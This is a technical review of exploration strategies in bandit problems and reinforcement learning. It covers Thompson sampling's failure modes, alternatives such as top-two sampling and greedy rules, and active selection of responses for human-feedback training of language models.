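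The agent can make the opposite mistake even when $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ is small. In the running example, let $Q$ be $\Pi$ conditioned on U being no better than K. The divergence is $\log(1/0.691) = 0.37$. The agent always pulls K and learns nothing, so the divergence stays at 0.37 and the agent loses 0.198 per round on average, the same as the greedy rule. If the prior favoured K more strongly, the divergence would be smaller.

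Occasional random pulls fix this under-exploration. Phan and colleagues prove that if the agent picks an arm at random with a probability that falls slowly enough, for example as $1/t$, then regret per round goes to zero, even if $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ is a large constant. The random pulls concentrate the posterior on the best arm, so $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ would be huge unless $Q$ also put most of its probability there. Random pulls don't help in the over-exploring case, where the posterior is already right but the agent samples from a different distribution.

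Their simulations match this. On a two-armed problem with a misleading prior, they multiplied the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5 or by 0.3, and both changes raised regret over 100 rounds. Random pulls lowered regret for the narrow version but not the wide one. On a problem with 50 arms and 3,000 rounds, random pulls also improved two common approximations, one that keeps five models and acts on one at a time, and another that ignores correlations between arms.

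The two bad approximations each have a small error in one direction and a very large one in the other, which suggests that the agent needs a stronger condition than a small error in one direction. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) gives a condition that preserves the growth rate of the regret bound and only requires the error to be finite, not small.

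### Routes with many segments

In a combinatorial bandit, each choice is a set of items, such as the road segments of a route, and the reward is the sum of the items' rewards. The agent sees the reward from every segment it uses. *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions* (Zhang and Combes, 2021) studies a problem with two routes that have $m$ segments each and share none. Suppose every segment of the better route always gives a reward of 1, and each segment of the worse route gives 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. The agent starts with independent uniform priors on the segments' mean rewards.

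If the agent starts with the worse route and gets to know it well, its draws for that route add up to about $0.9m$. It switches only if its draws for the untried segments add up to more, which has a probability of 1 in 10 for one segment, 1 in 3,840 for five and 1 in 3.6 million for ten. High and low draws cancel out over a long route, so the total for the untried route is nearly always close to $m/2$ and the agent acts almost greedily. A UCB agent avoids this because it adds a positive bonus for every segment, so the bonuses accumulate over the route.

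Zhang and Combes prove that when Thompson sampling chooses between routes made of several segments, its regret can grow exponentially with the number of segments. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for about the first $2^m m!$ rounds, where $m$ is the number of segments. With ten segments, that is 3.7 billion rounds. In simulations with 14 segments, more than a tenth of runs had not tried the better route after 50,000 rounds.

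The research note *What are Bandits, and Why Does Thompson Sampling Work?* points out that none of this contradicts the Bayesian regret bounds, which average over the prior. Independent uniform priors imply that a ten-segment route has a 1 in 3.6 million chance of having a mean reward above 9, and Thompson sampling tries the route about as often as this belief justifies. The problem is the prior, which looks uninformative about each segment but implies an extremely confident belief about the total.

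Making the agent try each route a fixed number of times at the start doesn't solve the problem. Say each route has 100 segments, each segment of the worse route gives a reward with probability 0.999, and the agent must try each route ten times. The worse route has a 37% chance of a perfect record. If it does, both routes have an estimated mean of 11/12 per segment, because the prior still pulls the estimates down. If the agent happens to use the worse route a little more, that route's estimated total rises towards 99.9, while the better route's stays near 91.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The agent will then practically never switch. Zhang and Combes prove that for any fixed number of compulsory tries, regret is still exponential in $m$ if the gap between the routes is small enough, so an agent would have to know the gap to choose the right number.

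Zhang and Combes later proposed a repair that widens the draws instead. *Thompson Sampling For Combinatorial Bandits* (2024) uses normal draws whose variance includes an extra factor that starts large and shrinks over time. With 50 segments, the standard deviation after 20,000 rounds is still about eight times that of an ordinary normal posterior. This roughly offsets the cancelling between the segments' draws, which makes the spread of a 50-segment total $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ times smaller than the sum of the segments' spreads.

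One test used two 50-item choices whose items gave a reward with probability 0.7 and 0.9. Over 20,000 rounds, ordinary Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while the widened version's was far lower. The widened version's regret bound is polynomial in the number of segments, but its degree is as high as 30, so the bound is of little use for practical problems.

Zhang and Combes call it a paradox that the agent does much better by pretending that rewards are normally distributed than by using the correct model, in which they are 0 or 1. The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the correct model came with a prior that almost ruled out the truth about the better route, and the agent that did better also used deliberately wider draws.

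### More arms than the agent can try

With many separate arms, Thompson sampling explores too much. Suppose an agent has 1,000 arms with rewards of 0 or 1, a uniform prior for each, and only 1,000 rounds. After 100 rounds, it knows that one arm has a mean reward of 0.95. It goes back to that arm only if none of the 900 untried arms gets a draw above 0.95, which has a probability of $0.95^{900}$, or about $10^{-20}$. It therefore keeps pulling new arms, which have an average reward of 0.5, until the rounds run out.

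Ian Osband's *Delightful Exploration* proposes a greedy agent that sometimes overrides its own choice, but only when an alternative is worth trying. Let $v$ be the highest posterior mean. The expected improvement of arm $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta_a - v, 0)]$, the average amount by which it beats $v$, counting zero when it doesn't. Its surprisal is $-\log$ of the probability with which the greedy policy chooses it, measured relative to the favourite and capped at 10. In each round:

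1. With probability $1 - \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t = 100/(100+t)$, the agent follows the greedy policy.
2. Otherwise it looks for arms whose expected improvement times surprisal is at least a price $\lambda$, set to 0.1.
3. If there are any, it picks one with probability proportional to that product. If there are none, it follows the greedy policy.

For a strictly greedy policy, every arm except the favourite has a surprisal of 10, so an arm qualifies if its expected improvement is at least 0.01. In the running example, U's expected improvement is 0.198, and it qualifies easily. After a reward of 2, U is the favourite and K has no chance of beating 1, so the agent always pulls U and avoids the pulls of K that Thompson sampling wastes. (The experiments used a slightly random greedy policy.)

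The rule has a precedent in economics, Martin Weitzman's Pandora problem. Each box contains an unknown prize $X$ and costs $c$ to open, and the player keeps the best prize found. A box's reservation value $z$ solves $\mathbb{E}[\max(X - z, 0)] = c$. The best strategy is to open the boxes with the highest reservation values first and stop once the best prize so far exceeds every remaining reservation value. Osband's condition is the same if opening a box costs $\lambda$ divided by the arm's surprisal. The match is exact only if one pull reveals an arm's value, whereas a pull in a bandit gives a noisy reward.

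The condition gives a cut-off for untried arms. With a uniform prior, the expected improvement is

$$\int_v^1 (x - v)\,dx = \frac{(1-v)^2}{2}.$$

An untried arm qualifies if $10 \times (1-v)^2/2 \ge 0.1$, where $v$ is the favourite's posterior mean. This requires $v \le 1 - \sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.859$. Above that threshold, the agent ignores untried arms, however many there are. A new arm that succeeds six times in a row has a posterior mean of 7/8, which is above the threshold. If it then fails once, its mean drops to 7/9 and untried arms qualify again.

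Osband used the same settings in all three experiments:

- **Separate arms.** With up to 1,000 arms, 1,000 rounds and 100 seeds, the new rule matched Thompson sampling at 10 arms. Its regret stayed nearly flat as the number of arms grew, while that of Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy rose.
- **Linear bandits.** With 100 arms, the new rule had lower regret than both alternatives at every number of features and every noise level tested.
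- **DeepSea.** On grids with sides of 2 to 50, over 1,000 episodes and 30 seeds, it matched or beat Thompson sampling with one draw per episode. Here the rule used a simpler stand-in for expected improvement, because the exact quantity is intractable.

Osband didn't compare it with VBOS, K-learning or information-directed sampling, so we don't know how much of the gain is specific to this rule.

The saving also has a drawback in long problems. The best of 1,000 uniform arms has a value of about 0.999, so an agent that settles for 0.86 loses about 0.14 per round. In theory, lowering the price for longer problems fixes this. If one pull revealed an arm's value and there were unlimited arms, the best price for $n$ rounds would be $5/n$, which raises the cut-off to 0.968 for 1,000 rounds. But the agent also needs enough override rounds to find an arm above the cut-off. The standard schedule provides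 only about 240 in the first 1,000 rounds, and their number grows logarithmically after that.

Osband proves that once the agent has enough data to tell a worse arm from the best one, overrides select the worse arm only a limited number of times, and this limit doesn't depend on the number of arms. The whole rule has no regret bound, because the greedy part can still settle on the wrong arm. This seemed rare with uniform priors, but Osband warns that exploration could stop too early under harder ones.

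## Why exploration can help an agent that only exploits

If an agent that only exploits has one choice left, its beliefs are correct and the rewards are fixed, exploration can't improve that choice. Say the agent picks arm $a$ with probability $\pi_a$. Given the history, any randomness in the pick, including a posterior draw, is independent of the true means, so the expected reward is

$$\sum_a \pi_a\,\mu_a \le \max_a \mu_a.$$

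The left side is a weighted average of the posterior means, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which the greedy rule attains. In the running example, where the belief about U is $N(0,1)$ and K gives a reward of 0.5, the expected regret from a single choice is 0.198 for the greedy rule and 0.352 for Thompson sampling. After U gives a reward of 2, these regrets are 0.100 and 0.220. Adding an entropy bonus doesn't help, since it also moves probability away from the arm with the highest posterior mean.

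This result holds only if no later choice can depend on what the agent learns, the reward from this choice counts, the rewards can't respond to the agent's policy, and the agent's beliefs are right. Exploration can help when any of these conditions fails, though for a different reason in each case, and Thompson sampling is often not the best way to explore.

### Learning now and exploiting later

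Suppose one pull of U revealed its mean exactly. Pulling U instead of K lowers the agent's expected reward in that round from 0.5 to 0. From then on, a greedy agent always takes the better arm, and its expected reward is 0.698 per round instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.198. The total expected gain is 0.396 after two later rounds and 0.593 after three, so the agent needs three to make up the expected loss of 0.5. If single rewards are noisy with variance 1, as in the earlier calculations, one pull raises the expected reward of later greedy choices by only about 0.100 per round, and the agent needs about five later rounds to break even.

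Information that costs nothing can't lower expected reward, provided the beliefs are correct. Write $\mu'_a$ for arm $a$'s posterior mean after the next observation. Before the observation, the expected value of $\mu'_a$ is today's $\mu_a$, and the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \mu'_a\big] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[\mu'_a] = \max_a \mu_a.$$

An agent gives up some reward in the rounds when it explores, and a longer future gives it more chances to make up for that loss.

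A greedy agent never makes the investment, so it never finds out whether U is better. Economists call this incomplete learning, and it can happen even when every choice produces some feedback. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who quotes a price $p$ to each customer and sees whether the customer buys. In one example, the probability of a sale is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$, and the seller doesn't know which. The best price is 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second.

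At a price of 1, both formulas give a 0.5 probability that the customer buys. A seller who assigns probability 2/3 to the second formula expects revenue of $p(1 - 0.5p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$. A greedy seller therefore charges 1, learns nothing from whether the customer buys, and charges 1 again. The loss is about 8% of revenue if the first formula is true and 6% if the second is. Harrison and colleagues show that greedy prices can also converge to such a price from other starting beliefs.

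The seller can escape by giving up very little revenue. A price of 1.1 lowers expected revenue from 0.500 to 0.495, and at that price the two formulas predict different sale probabilities, 0.41 and 0.47. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who always avoids prices at which the formulas nearly agree learns which formula is correct exponentially fast. Their two modified versions of the greedy rule lose at most a fixed total amount of revenue, however many customers arrive.

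Not all incomplete learning is a mistake. Many economic models discount the future, so that a reward $t$ rounds away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, with $\gamma$ below 1. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, analysed a seller who discounts in this way. As Qu and colleagues summarise the theorems, the optimal policy eventually settles on a single arm, and there is a positive probability that it is the wrong one. In the running example, even a pull that revealed U exactly would be worth making only if

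$$0.198\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0.5,$$

which requires $\gamma > 0.717$. An agent less patient than that is right, by its own objective, never to try U.

At the other extreme, some problems reward exploration forever. In *Exploration Unbound*, Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) describe an agent that guesses the opening numbers of a secret sequence and earns more for longer correct guesses. In one version, an agent that knows the first $k$ numbers can repeat them for a reward of $2^k$. It can also guess the next number, with a 1/4 chance of earning $2^{k+1}$ and a reward of $-2^k$ if it is wrong. The expected reward from guessing is $-2^k/4$, but a success doubles what the agent can earn in every later round.

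They prove that, for a patient enough agent, neither exploring in every round nor eventually stopping exploration for good is optimal. When rewards are bounded, however, some optimal policy does eventually stop exploring. They also conjecture that in the version above, the best policy for a very long horizon explores half the time, because at that rate safe rounds just offset wrong guesses. If the agent knows which round is last, it should still exploit in that round, by the one-choice result.

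Thompson sampling would explore such a sequence poorly, because it only tries actions that might be the best one. Arumugam and colleagues illustrate this with the task of guessing the first two digits of π. Only a two-digit guess can be optimal, so Thompson sampling tries only the 90 two-digit numbers and can need 90 rounds. A variant that aims for the first digit and then the second needs at most 20.

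### When only the recommendation counts

A company testing website designs may care mostly about the design it adopts at the end. In that case the rewards collected during the test don't matter, and the measure is simple regret, the expected shortfall of the arm $\hat a$ that the agent recommends after learning ends:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta^* - \theta_{\hat a}\big].$$

The recommendation is a single choice, so the agent should make it greedily, but collecting the data greedily can make that recommendation worse. Suppose the agent gets one practice pull in the running example before it recommends an arm. A greedy pull goes to K and leaves the simple regret at 0.198. Thompson sampling pulls U with probability 0.309, which lowers the regret to 0.167. Pulling U for certain lowers it to 0.098.

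With more practice pulls, Thompson sampling has a different problem, because it concentrates on the leading arm. Russo (2016) points out in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* that once the agent is 95% sure which arm is best, it tries the others only about once in 20 rounds. To become surer, it needs data on those arms too. If two arms have noise of variance 1 and the agent pulls one 95 times and the other 5 times, the variance of the estimated difference is $1/95 + 1/5 \approx 0.21$. With 50 pulls each, it is 0.04.

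The problem gets worse as confidence grows. Let $\delta$ be the remaining probability that the leader is not the best arm, and suppose each pull of the rival shrinks $\delta$ by a constant factor $e^{-c}$. Thompson sampling pulls the rival with probability $\delta$, so $\delta$ falls at a rate of about $c\,\delta^2$ per round, and after $t$ rounds it is roughly $1/(ct)$. An agent that gave the rival half of its pulls would have $\delta \approx e^{-ct/2}$. Russo's formal result has the same shape: doubt falls polynomially under Thompson sampling and exponentially under his alternative, top-two Thompson sampling. In its standard form, each round goes as follows:

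1. Draw a set of means from the posterior and note which arm wins.
2. With probability one half, pull that arm.
3. Otherwise, keep drawing until a different arm wins, and pull that one.

In the earlier example with two well-tested arms and a third tried only five times, Thompson sampling's probabilities were 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Top-two sampling gives about one half, zero and one half, so it still ignores the hopeless arm. With a fair coin, the exponent that governs how fast doubt about the best arm shrinks is within a factor of two of the best possible on every problem. But the rule can keep pulling an arm when the agent has nothing left to learn from it. In the running example, it would use half of its pulls on K, whose mean the agent already knows.

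Russo tested top-two sampling on five arms with success probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5 and uniform priors. Thompson sampling reached low levels of confidence just as quickly, but it needed over 60% more measurements to reach 95% confidence and over 250% more to reach 99%. Top-two sampling also needed fewer than half as many measurements as an even split over the five arms.

Other rules that earn high reward have the same difficulty. Russo cites a proof by Bubeck and colleagues that any algorithm whose regret grows only as $\log n$ is far from optimal at identifying the best arm. Such an algorithm rarely pulls inferior arms, but it needs those pulls to make a good final recommendation.

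The fix doesn't require a random draw to pick the leader. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) proves that guarantees for this family of rules still hold when the leader is the arm with the highest average reward so far. The agent then exploits in some rounds and tests a challenger in the others.

Optimism can also lead an agent to test the wrong arm. *Variance Driven Exploration* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three arms, each pulled 40 times. Arm 1 gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so its mean of 0.6 is the highest. By bad luck, its average so far is 0.42. The other two arms give almost exactly 0.59 and 0.56 every time. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.16$ raises arm 1's score to 0.58, which is below arm 2's average even before arm 2 gets its own bonus. A UCB agent therefore pulls arm 2 again, although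 it already knows that arm's mean almost exactly.

Their rule instead pulls the arm that would most reduce the variance of the final decision. It calculates each arm's reduction by multiplying the square of its softmax weight by the variance of its rewards and dividing by $N(N+1)$, where $N$ is its number of pulls. At a temperature of 0.1, arm 1 has a weight of only about 0.1, but the rule pulls it next because the standard deviation of its rewards is around 90 times that of the other arms. The temperature here sets how strongly a trailing arm can influence the decision, whereas in an entropy-regularised policy it sets how widely the choices are spread.

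### Hidden tasks and hostile rewards

So far exploration has helped by producing data. A random policy can also be best for an agent that learns nothing, if it has to fix its action probabilities before it knows the task or if an adversary sets the rewards.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, use the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. The agent keeps looking until it finds the cookie, and it uses the same probabilities on every attempt. If the cookie is in jar $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the agent looks there with probability $\pi_i$, the expected number of attempts is

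$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i}.$$

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one jar to the other doesn't change the objective to first order, so $p_i/\pi_i^2$ must be the same for both jars. The best policy is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$.

Suppose the cookie is in the first jar with probability 0.8 and in the second with probability 0.2. The square-root policy looks in the first jar two thirds of the time and takes 1.8 attempts on average. A greedy policy always looks in the first jar, so one time in five it never finds the cookie. Thompson sampling would match the probabilities and take 2 attempts on average, the same as choosing a jar by coin toss.

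The result assumes that the agent forgets its failures. An agent that remembered them would try the first jar and then the second, and need only 1.2 attempts on average. Randomness here substitutes for memory, so the result is most relevant to policies that stay fixed after training.

Entropy regularisation produces a softmax policy, which at a temperature of 1 equals the square-root policy if the reward for each jar is $\tfrac12\log p_i$. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that any entropy-regularised agent minimises regret in some hidden-task problem, though that problem may not be the one the designer cares about.

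Their other argument treats the entropy bonus as protection against an adversary. Let the adversary choose its own probabilities $q$ and pay the agent $r_a - \log q_a$ for action $a$, where $r_a$ is the original reward. The adversary does most harm by copying the agent's policy, $q = \pi$, so

$$\min_q \sum_a \pi_a\,(r_a - \log q_a) = \sum_a \pi_a r_a + H(\pi).$$

The right side is the entropy-regularised objective at a temperature of 1. Maximising it is the same as maximising the worst-case reward against this adversary.

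In the example, the original rewards are 2 and 1. Subtracting $\log 2$ from every reward does not change any choice, and it means that $q = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ gives the original rewards. The adversary can then lower one action's reward by up to 0.69, but only by raising the other's.

| Policy | Expected reward with the original rewards | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2 | 1.31 |
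| Softmax (73% and 27%) | 1.73 | 1.62 |

The agent gives up 0.27 of reward for protection worth 0.31 against an adversary. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely an adversary is and whether its options resemble those in the theorem. An opponent who knows the agent's probabilities is realistic in a game such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always picks rock loses to anyone who notices. The matrix game in which Thompson sampling failed also had such an opponent, but the agent lost reward there by randomising in the wrong rounds.

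Eysenbach and Levine suggest that these results explain why people and animals often match probabilities. If one of two options wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, matching wins 58% of the time, while always choosing the first wins 70%. In a comparison they cite, Yale students nearly always matched while rats almost always maximised. They suggest that evolution favoured creatures that could cope with uncertain tasks and adversaries. This is speculative, but it gives a reason for behaviour that looks like a mistake in the laboratory version of the task.

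### When the beliefs are wrong

The one-choice result uses the agent's own posterior means. If those are wrong, the greedy choice may be much worse than the agent expects, and the agent finds out only by trying another action.

Thompson sampling protects poorly against overconfidence because its exploration depends on the same overconfident beliefs. Suppose the agent believes that U's mean is $N(0, 0.1^2)$ when it is really 1. Thompson sampling has about a three in ten million chance of trying U each round. Softmax at a temperature of 0.62 tries it in 30.9% of rounds, however sure the agent is. With noise of variance 1, U's posterior mean passes the other arm's mean of 0.5 after about 100 pulls, so the softmax agent discovers its error within about 320 rounds on average. Exploring at a fixed temperature limits the damage from badly wrong beliefs, but it wastes pulls when the beliefs are right.

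In *we can do better than argmax*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gavin and Jan make a related case for using softmax to spread a charitable community's people and money across causes, because noisy estimates tend to overstate the value of the top-ranked cause. They concede that ideal maximisers choosing among whole decision procedures could get the same benefits.

The agent's model of how the world responds to its actions may also be wrong. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained policies to push a puck to a goal and then placed an obstacle in the way. The policy from standard training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The entropy-regularised policy used many routes, some of which still worked.

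Entropy-regularised training provably maximises a lower bound on the reward under the worst of a set of allowed changes to the environment. The set is at least as large as the policy's entropy. The guarantee needs a fairly large entropy bonus, and it doesn't cover the reward the agent trains on. To get the guarantee for a reward $r$, the agent has to train on a pessimistic version, based on $\log r$, that also favours states with unpredictable outcomes.

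### When greedy learning is enough

Even when learning matters, an agent may get enough information without deliberately exploring. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies problems in which each round brings a new person described by a list of numbers $X$, and each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. For example, a doctor choosing between two drugs may believe that one suits older patients and the other younger ones. Because patients' ages vary, a greedy doctor then keeps prescribing both drugs and learning about them.

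The formal condition, covariate diversity, says that for every vector $u$ the smallest eigenvalue of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X X^\top \,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\big]$$

is at least some fixed positive number. Here $u$ stands for the difference between the estimated weights of two arms, so the indicator picks out the people for whom the first arm looks better. The condition means that, whatever the current estimates, those people are varied enough to teach the agent about every weight. With two arms, the greedy rule's regret then grows at the best possible rate.

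The running example fails the condition because it is an ordinary bandit, in which $X$ is always 1. Setting $u = -1$ then makes the matrix zero, because no one arrives for whom the arm looks better. Adding a constant term to each person's description breaks the condition in the same way. When the condition fails, or when there are more than two arms, the greedy rule still finds the best policy with some probability, but its expected regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

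Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if a statistical test shows that the estimates aren't improving fast enough. In their simulations, it beat the standard algorithms even where the diversity condition failed. They also cite a study by Bietti and colleagues in which the greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public data sets. This is strong evidence that real contexts often vary enough for the greedy rule to do well, at least in data sets like those.

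A large number of arms can have a similar effect. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) considers problems with at least $\sqrt{n}$ arms for $n$ rounds, such as 100 arms for 10,000 rounds. Its greedy rule pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest average. The rule abandons many good arms after unlucky rewards, but it needs only one good arm whose average stays high. If each arm has a 2% chance of being such an arm, the probability that there are none is 13% with 100 arms and about 0.004% with 500.

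In 400 simulated runs, with means spread evenly between 0 and 1 and normal noise, the greedy rule beat both Thompson sampling and UCB, and it did even better when applied to a random subset of $n^{2/3}$ arms. Bayati and colleagues prove that for rewards of 0 or 1, the regret of the greedy rule on a well-chosen subset grows as $\sqrt{n}$ up to logarithmic factors, the best possible rate. Their guarantee is weaker for other rewards. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor and Louëdec, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for continuous and infinite sets of arms, and finds that the greedy rule's theoretical disadvantage shrinks over shorter horizons.

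But the first pass over the arms is itself exploration, and in the running example it would be a greedy agent's only chance to discover that U is better. The finding is better described as support for exploring briefly and then stopping than as a reason not to explore.

### Exploration from a reward-only objective

An agent may also learn to explore because its training rewards the results of exploring. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to choose among three arms, using an objective with no entropy term and no uncertainty bonus. The arms stayed the same for a random number of rounds before a new set replaced them. The model could read its recent actions and rewards.

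On a scale where random choice scores 0 and always choosing the best arm scores 1, the results depended on how long each set of arms lasted:

| Average rounds with the same arms | Epsilon-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

With one round per set, there was nothing to learn that would help later, and no method did much better than chance. Memory also mattered, as the model scored 0.547 when it could read back 64 tokens and −0.052 when it could read only 32.

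"Exploitation" has a broader meaning in the title than it does here. The training objective counted rewards from later rounds, with a discount factor of 0.9, so information had value to the agent for the same reason as in the break-even calculation. The experiment supports the claim that an agent doesn't need a separate exploration bonus if it maximises reward over a long enough future and can remember what it found. This claim doesn't cover an agent that maximises only its next reward.

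Rentschler and Roberts also tested that case, by setting the discount factor to zero, and the model did about as well on the bandits. They attribute this to "pseudo-Thompson sampling", meaning that after a long and messy history, the model's reward estimates may vary as if it had drawn them from a posterior. As evidence, they show that its choices differed a lot between repeated trials at first and became more consistent later. But each trial began with a different set of randomly generated episodes in the model's memory, and a greedy agent would also choose differently after different histories. The training data also came from random actions, so the set-up supplied some of the exploration that the objective left out.

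The explanation also fits longer tasks less well. Rentschler and Roberts ran the same comparison on small grids, where the model had to reach a goal over several moves while avoiding holes. The model that ignored rewards from later episodes scored 0.408, against 0.670 for the one that counted them.

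## Experiments that measure exploitation after exploration

Rentschler and Roberts counted every reward that their model earned, including those from rounds when it was still finding out which arm was best. Their score therefore includes the reward lost by exploring. A score that starts only after exploration ends measures what the agent learned, and it can rank agents differently. In the running example, it takes about five later greedy choices to make up the reward lost by pulling U once. After three of them, the agent that explored is still 0.2 behind in total reward, but it is ahead if we count only those three choices.

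*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes a rule called explore-then-commit, which separates exploration from exploitation. The agent acts at random for a fixed number of rounds, fits a model that predicts rewards, and from then on takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Most of the experiments below keep the two phases separate but choose exploratory actions more selectively.

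### Choosing which responses to show a rater

When a language model trains on human feedback, its reward model learns from raters' choices between two responses to a prompt. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested how much it matters which two responses the rater sees.

For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses, and the agent picked two. A simulated rater, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro, then chose between them. The rater agreed with real human choices about 75% of the time. The agent updated its own reward model after every 32 prompts. Afterwards, each agent was tested on 2,048 new prompts. For each one, it chose from 100 candidates the response that its reward model scored highest, and the rater compared that response with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Every agent therefore exploited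 in the same way, however it had collected its data.

| Rule | Estimates its uncertainty | How it picks the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | no | takes two samples from the language model |
| Boltzmann | no | samples both by softmax over the reward model's scores |
| Infomax | yes | takes the pair for which the rater's preference is most uncertain |
| Double Thompson sampling | yes | draws one reward model and takes its top response, then draws again until a different response comes top |

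The last two rules represented uncertainty with an ensemble of ten small networks and drew a reward model by picking one of the ten. Averaged over five seeds, double Thompson sampling won more comparisons than any other rule. It needed about a tenth of the 30,000 queries that passive sampling used to reach the same performance.

Infomax and double Thompson sampling used the same kind of ensemble, so the difference between them comes from the sampling scheme. Infomax did very well at first but ended far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it gathers information whether or not the information helps to find the best response.

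The earlier example with three arms shows how this can happen. Suppose the arms are three responses. The agent knows the scores of responses 1 and 2 well (0.60 and 0.40) but barely knows the score of response 3 (about 0.43). Double Thompson sampling compares responses 1 and 3 almost every time, because response 2 almost never has the highest sampled score. Infomax slightly favours comparing responses 2 and 3, because the rater's preference between them is a little more uncertain, even though response 2 is almost certainly not the best. Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 0.1 includes response 2 in about 45% of its comparisons.

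The gain from the uncertainty estimates is harder to isolate, because Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling also differ in their selection rule. But Dwaracherla and colleagues tried Boltzmann temperatures from 0.0001 to 1,000, as well as a version that always included the top-scoring response, and found no better rule that didn't use uncertainty estimates. The ensemble was also no better than a single network at predicting individual comparisons, but it was much better at predicting several comparisons jointly, which requires knowing which errors tend to occur together. So the gain probably comes from the uncertainty estimates rather than from more accurate scores.

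Boltzmann exploration worked best at low temperatures and behaved like passive sampling at high ones. In this setting, spreading choices more widely without knowing where the uncertainty lay made the results worse.

### Training the language model at the same time

Gemini Nano did not change in that experiment, because the agent only chose among its responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) let the language model learn as well. They report that earlier work on active exploration achieved gains of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts.

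The experiments used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 200,000 varied training prompts and a simulated rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. While gathering feedback, the model explored by sampling each token at random from its five most likely options. The scored policy was deterministic and always chose the most likely token. The rater compared its responses with those the model gave before the feedback training, using 1,000 held-out prompts.

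They compared four algorithms:

1. **Offline.** The original model writes all the response pairs. A reward model learns from the rater's choices, and then the language model trains on its scores.
2. **Periodic.** The same process runs again after every 25,600 choices, with new pairs from the latest model.
3. **Online.** Both models update after every 64 choices. The rater sees two responses picked at random from sixteen.
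4. **Information-directed.** This is the online algorithm with an ensemble that estimates uncertainty about rewards and guides the choice of responses.

The information-directed version matched the offline one with fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000. This tenfold gain is larger than the earlier ones, but it is the difference between the first and last algorithms, so it also includes the benefit of updating both models continuously. Only the difference between the third and fourth algorithms measures what the uncertainty estimates add.

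Earlier online algorithms collapsed after a certain number of batches. The language model's training signal for a response is the reward model's estimate of the probability that it beats another response, minus one half. If that probability is 0.7, the signals for the two responses are 0.2 and −0.2. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every signal. Adding 0.02, for example, would make these signals 0.22 and −0.18. This change is unrelated to exploration, but without it a better choice of questions might not have produced a better model.

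Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would be as useful as a billion offline ones, a thousandfold gain. Their experiments had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve by a factor of about 5,000. I would treat it as a guess about the trend. They measured the tenfold gain, though with simulated raters.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

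Recommender systems learn from live users, so the harm from exploration is visible. Xu, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems*, describe the common belief that exploration worsens the user's experience now but brings benefits later through a better model. They argue that recommender systems inherently need exploration anyway.

An A/B test, the usual way to test a change, assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the two groups. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that these tests often show no benefit from exploration, or even a loss. One reason is that the benefit arrives after the test ends. Another is that when exploring users discover a good new video, the system can recommend it to everyone, so the comparison group can benefit too.

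Suppose that recommending untested videos to everyone would reduce each user's enjoyment by 1 unit a day, but would uncover good videos that add 3 units a day. If a test explores with only 5% of users, it uncovers about a twentieth of those videos, which add 0.15 units. The other 95% can watch these videos too, so the test shows a loss of 1 unit from exploring, although exploring with everyone would give each user a net gain of 2 units.

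Su and colleagues address this by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users explore and see only 5% of the videos, while an equally large group without exploration sees a different 5%. Each video then receives as much exploration as it would at full scale, and only the exploring group benefits from what exploration discovers. Comparing the groups shows how many more videos find an audience because of exploration.

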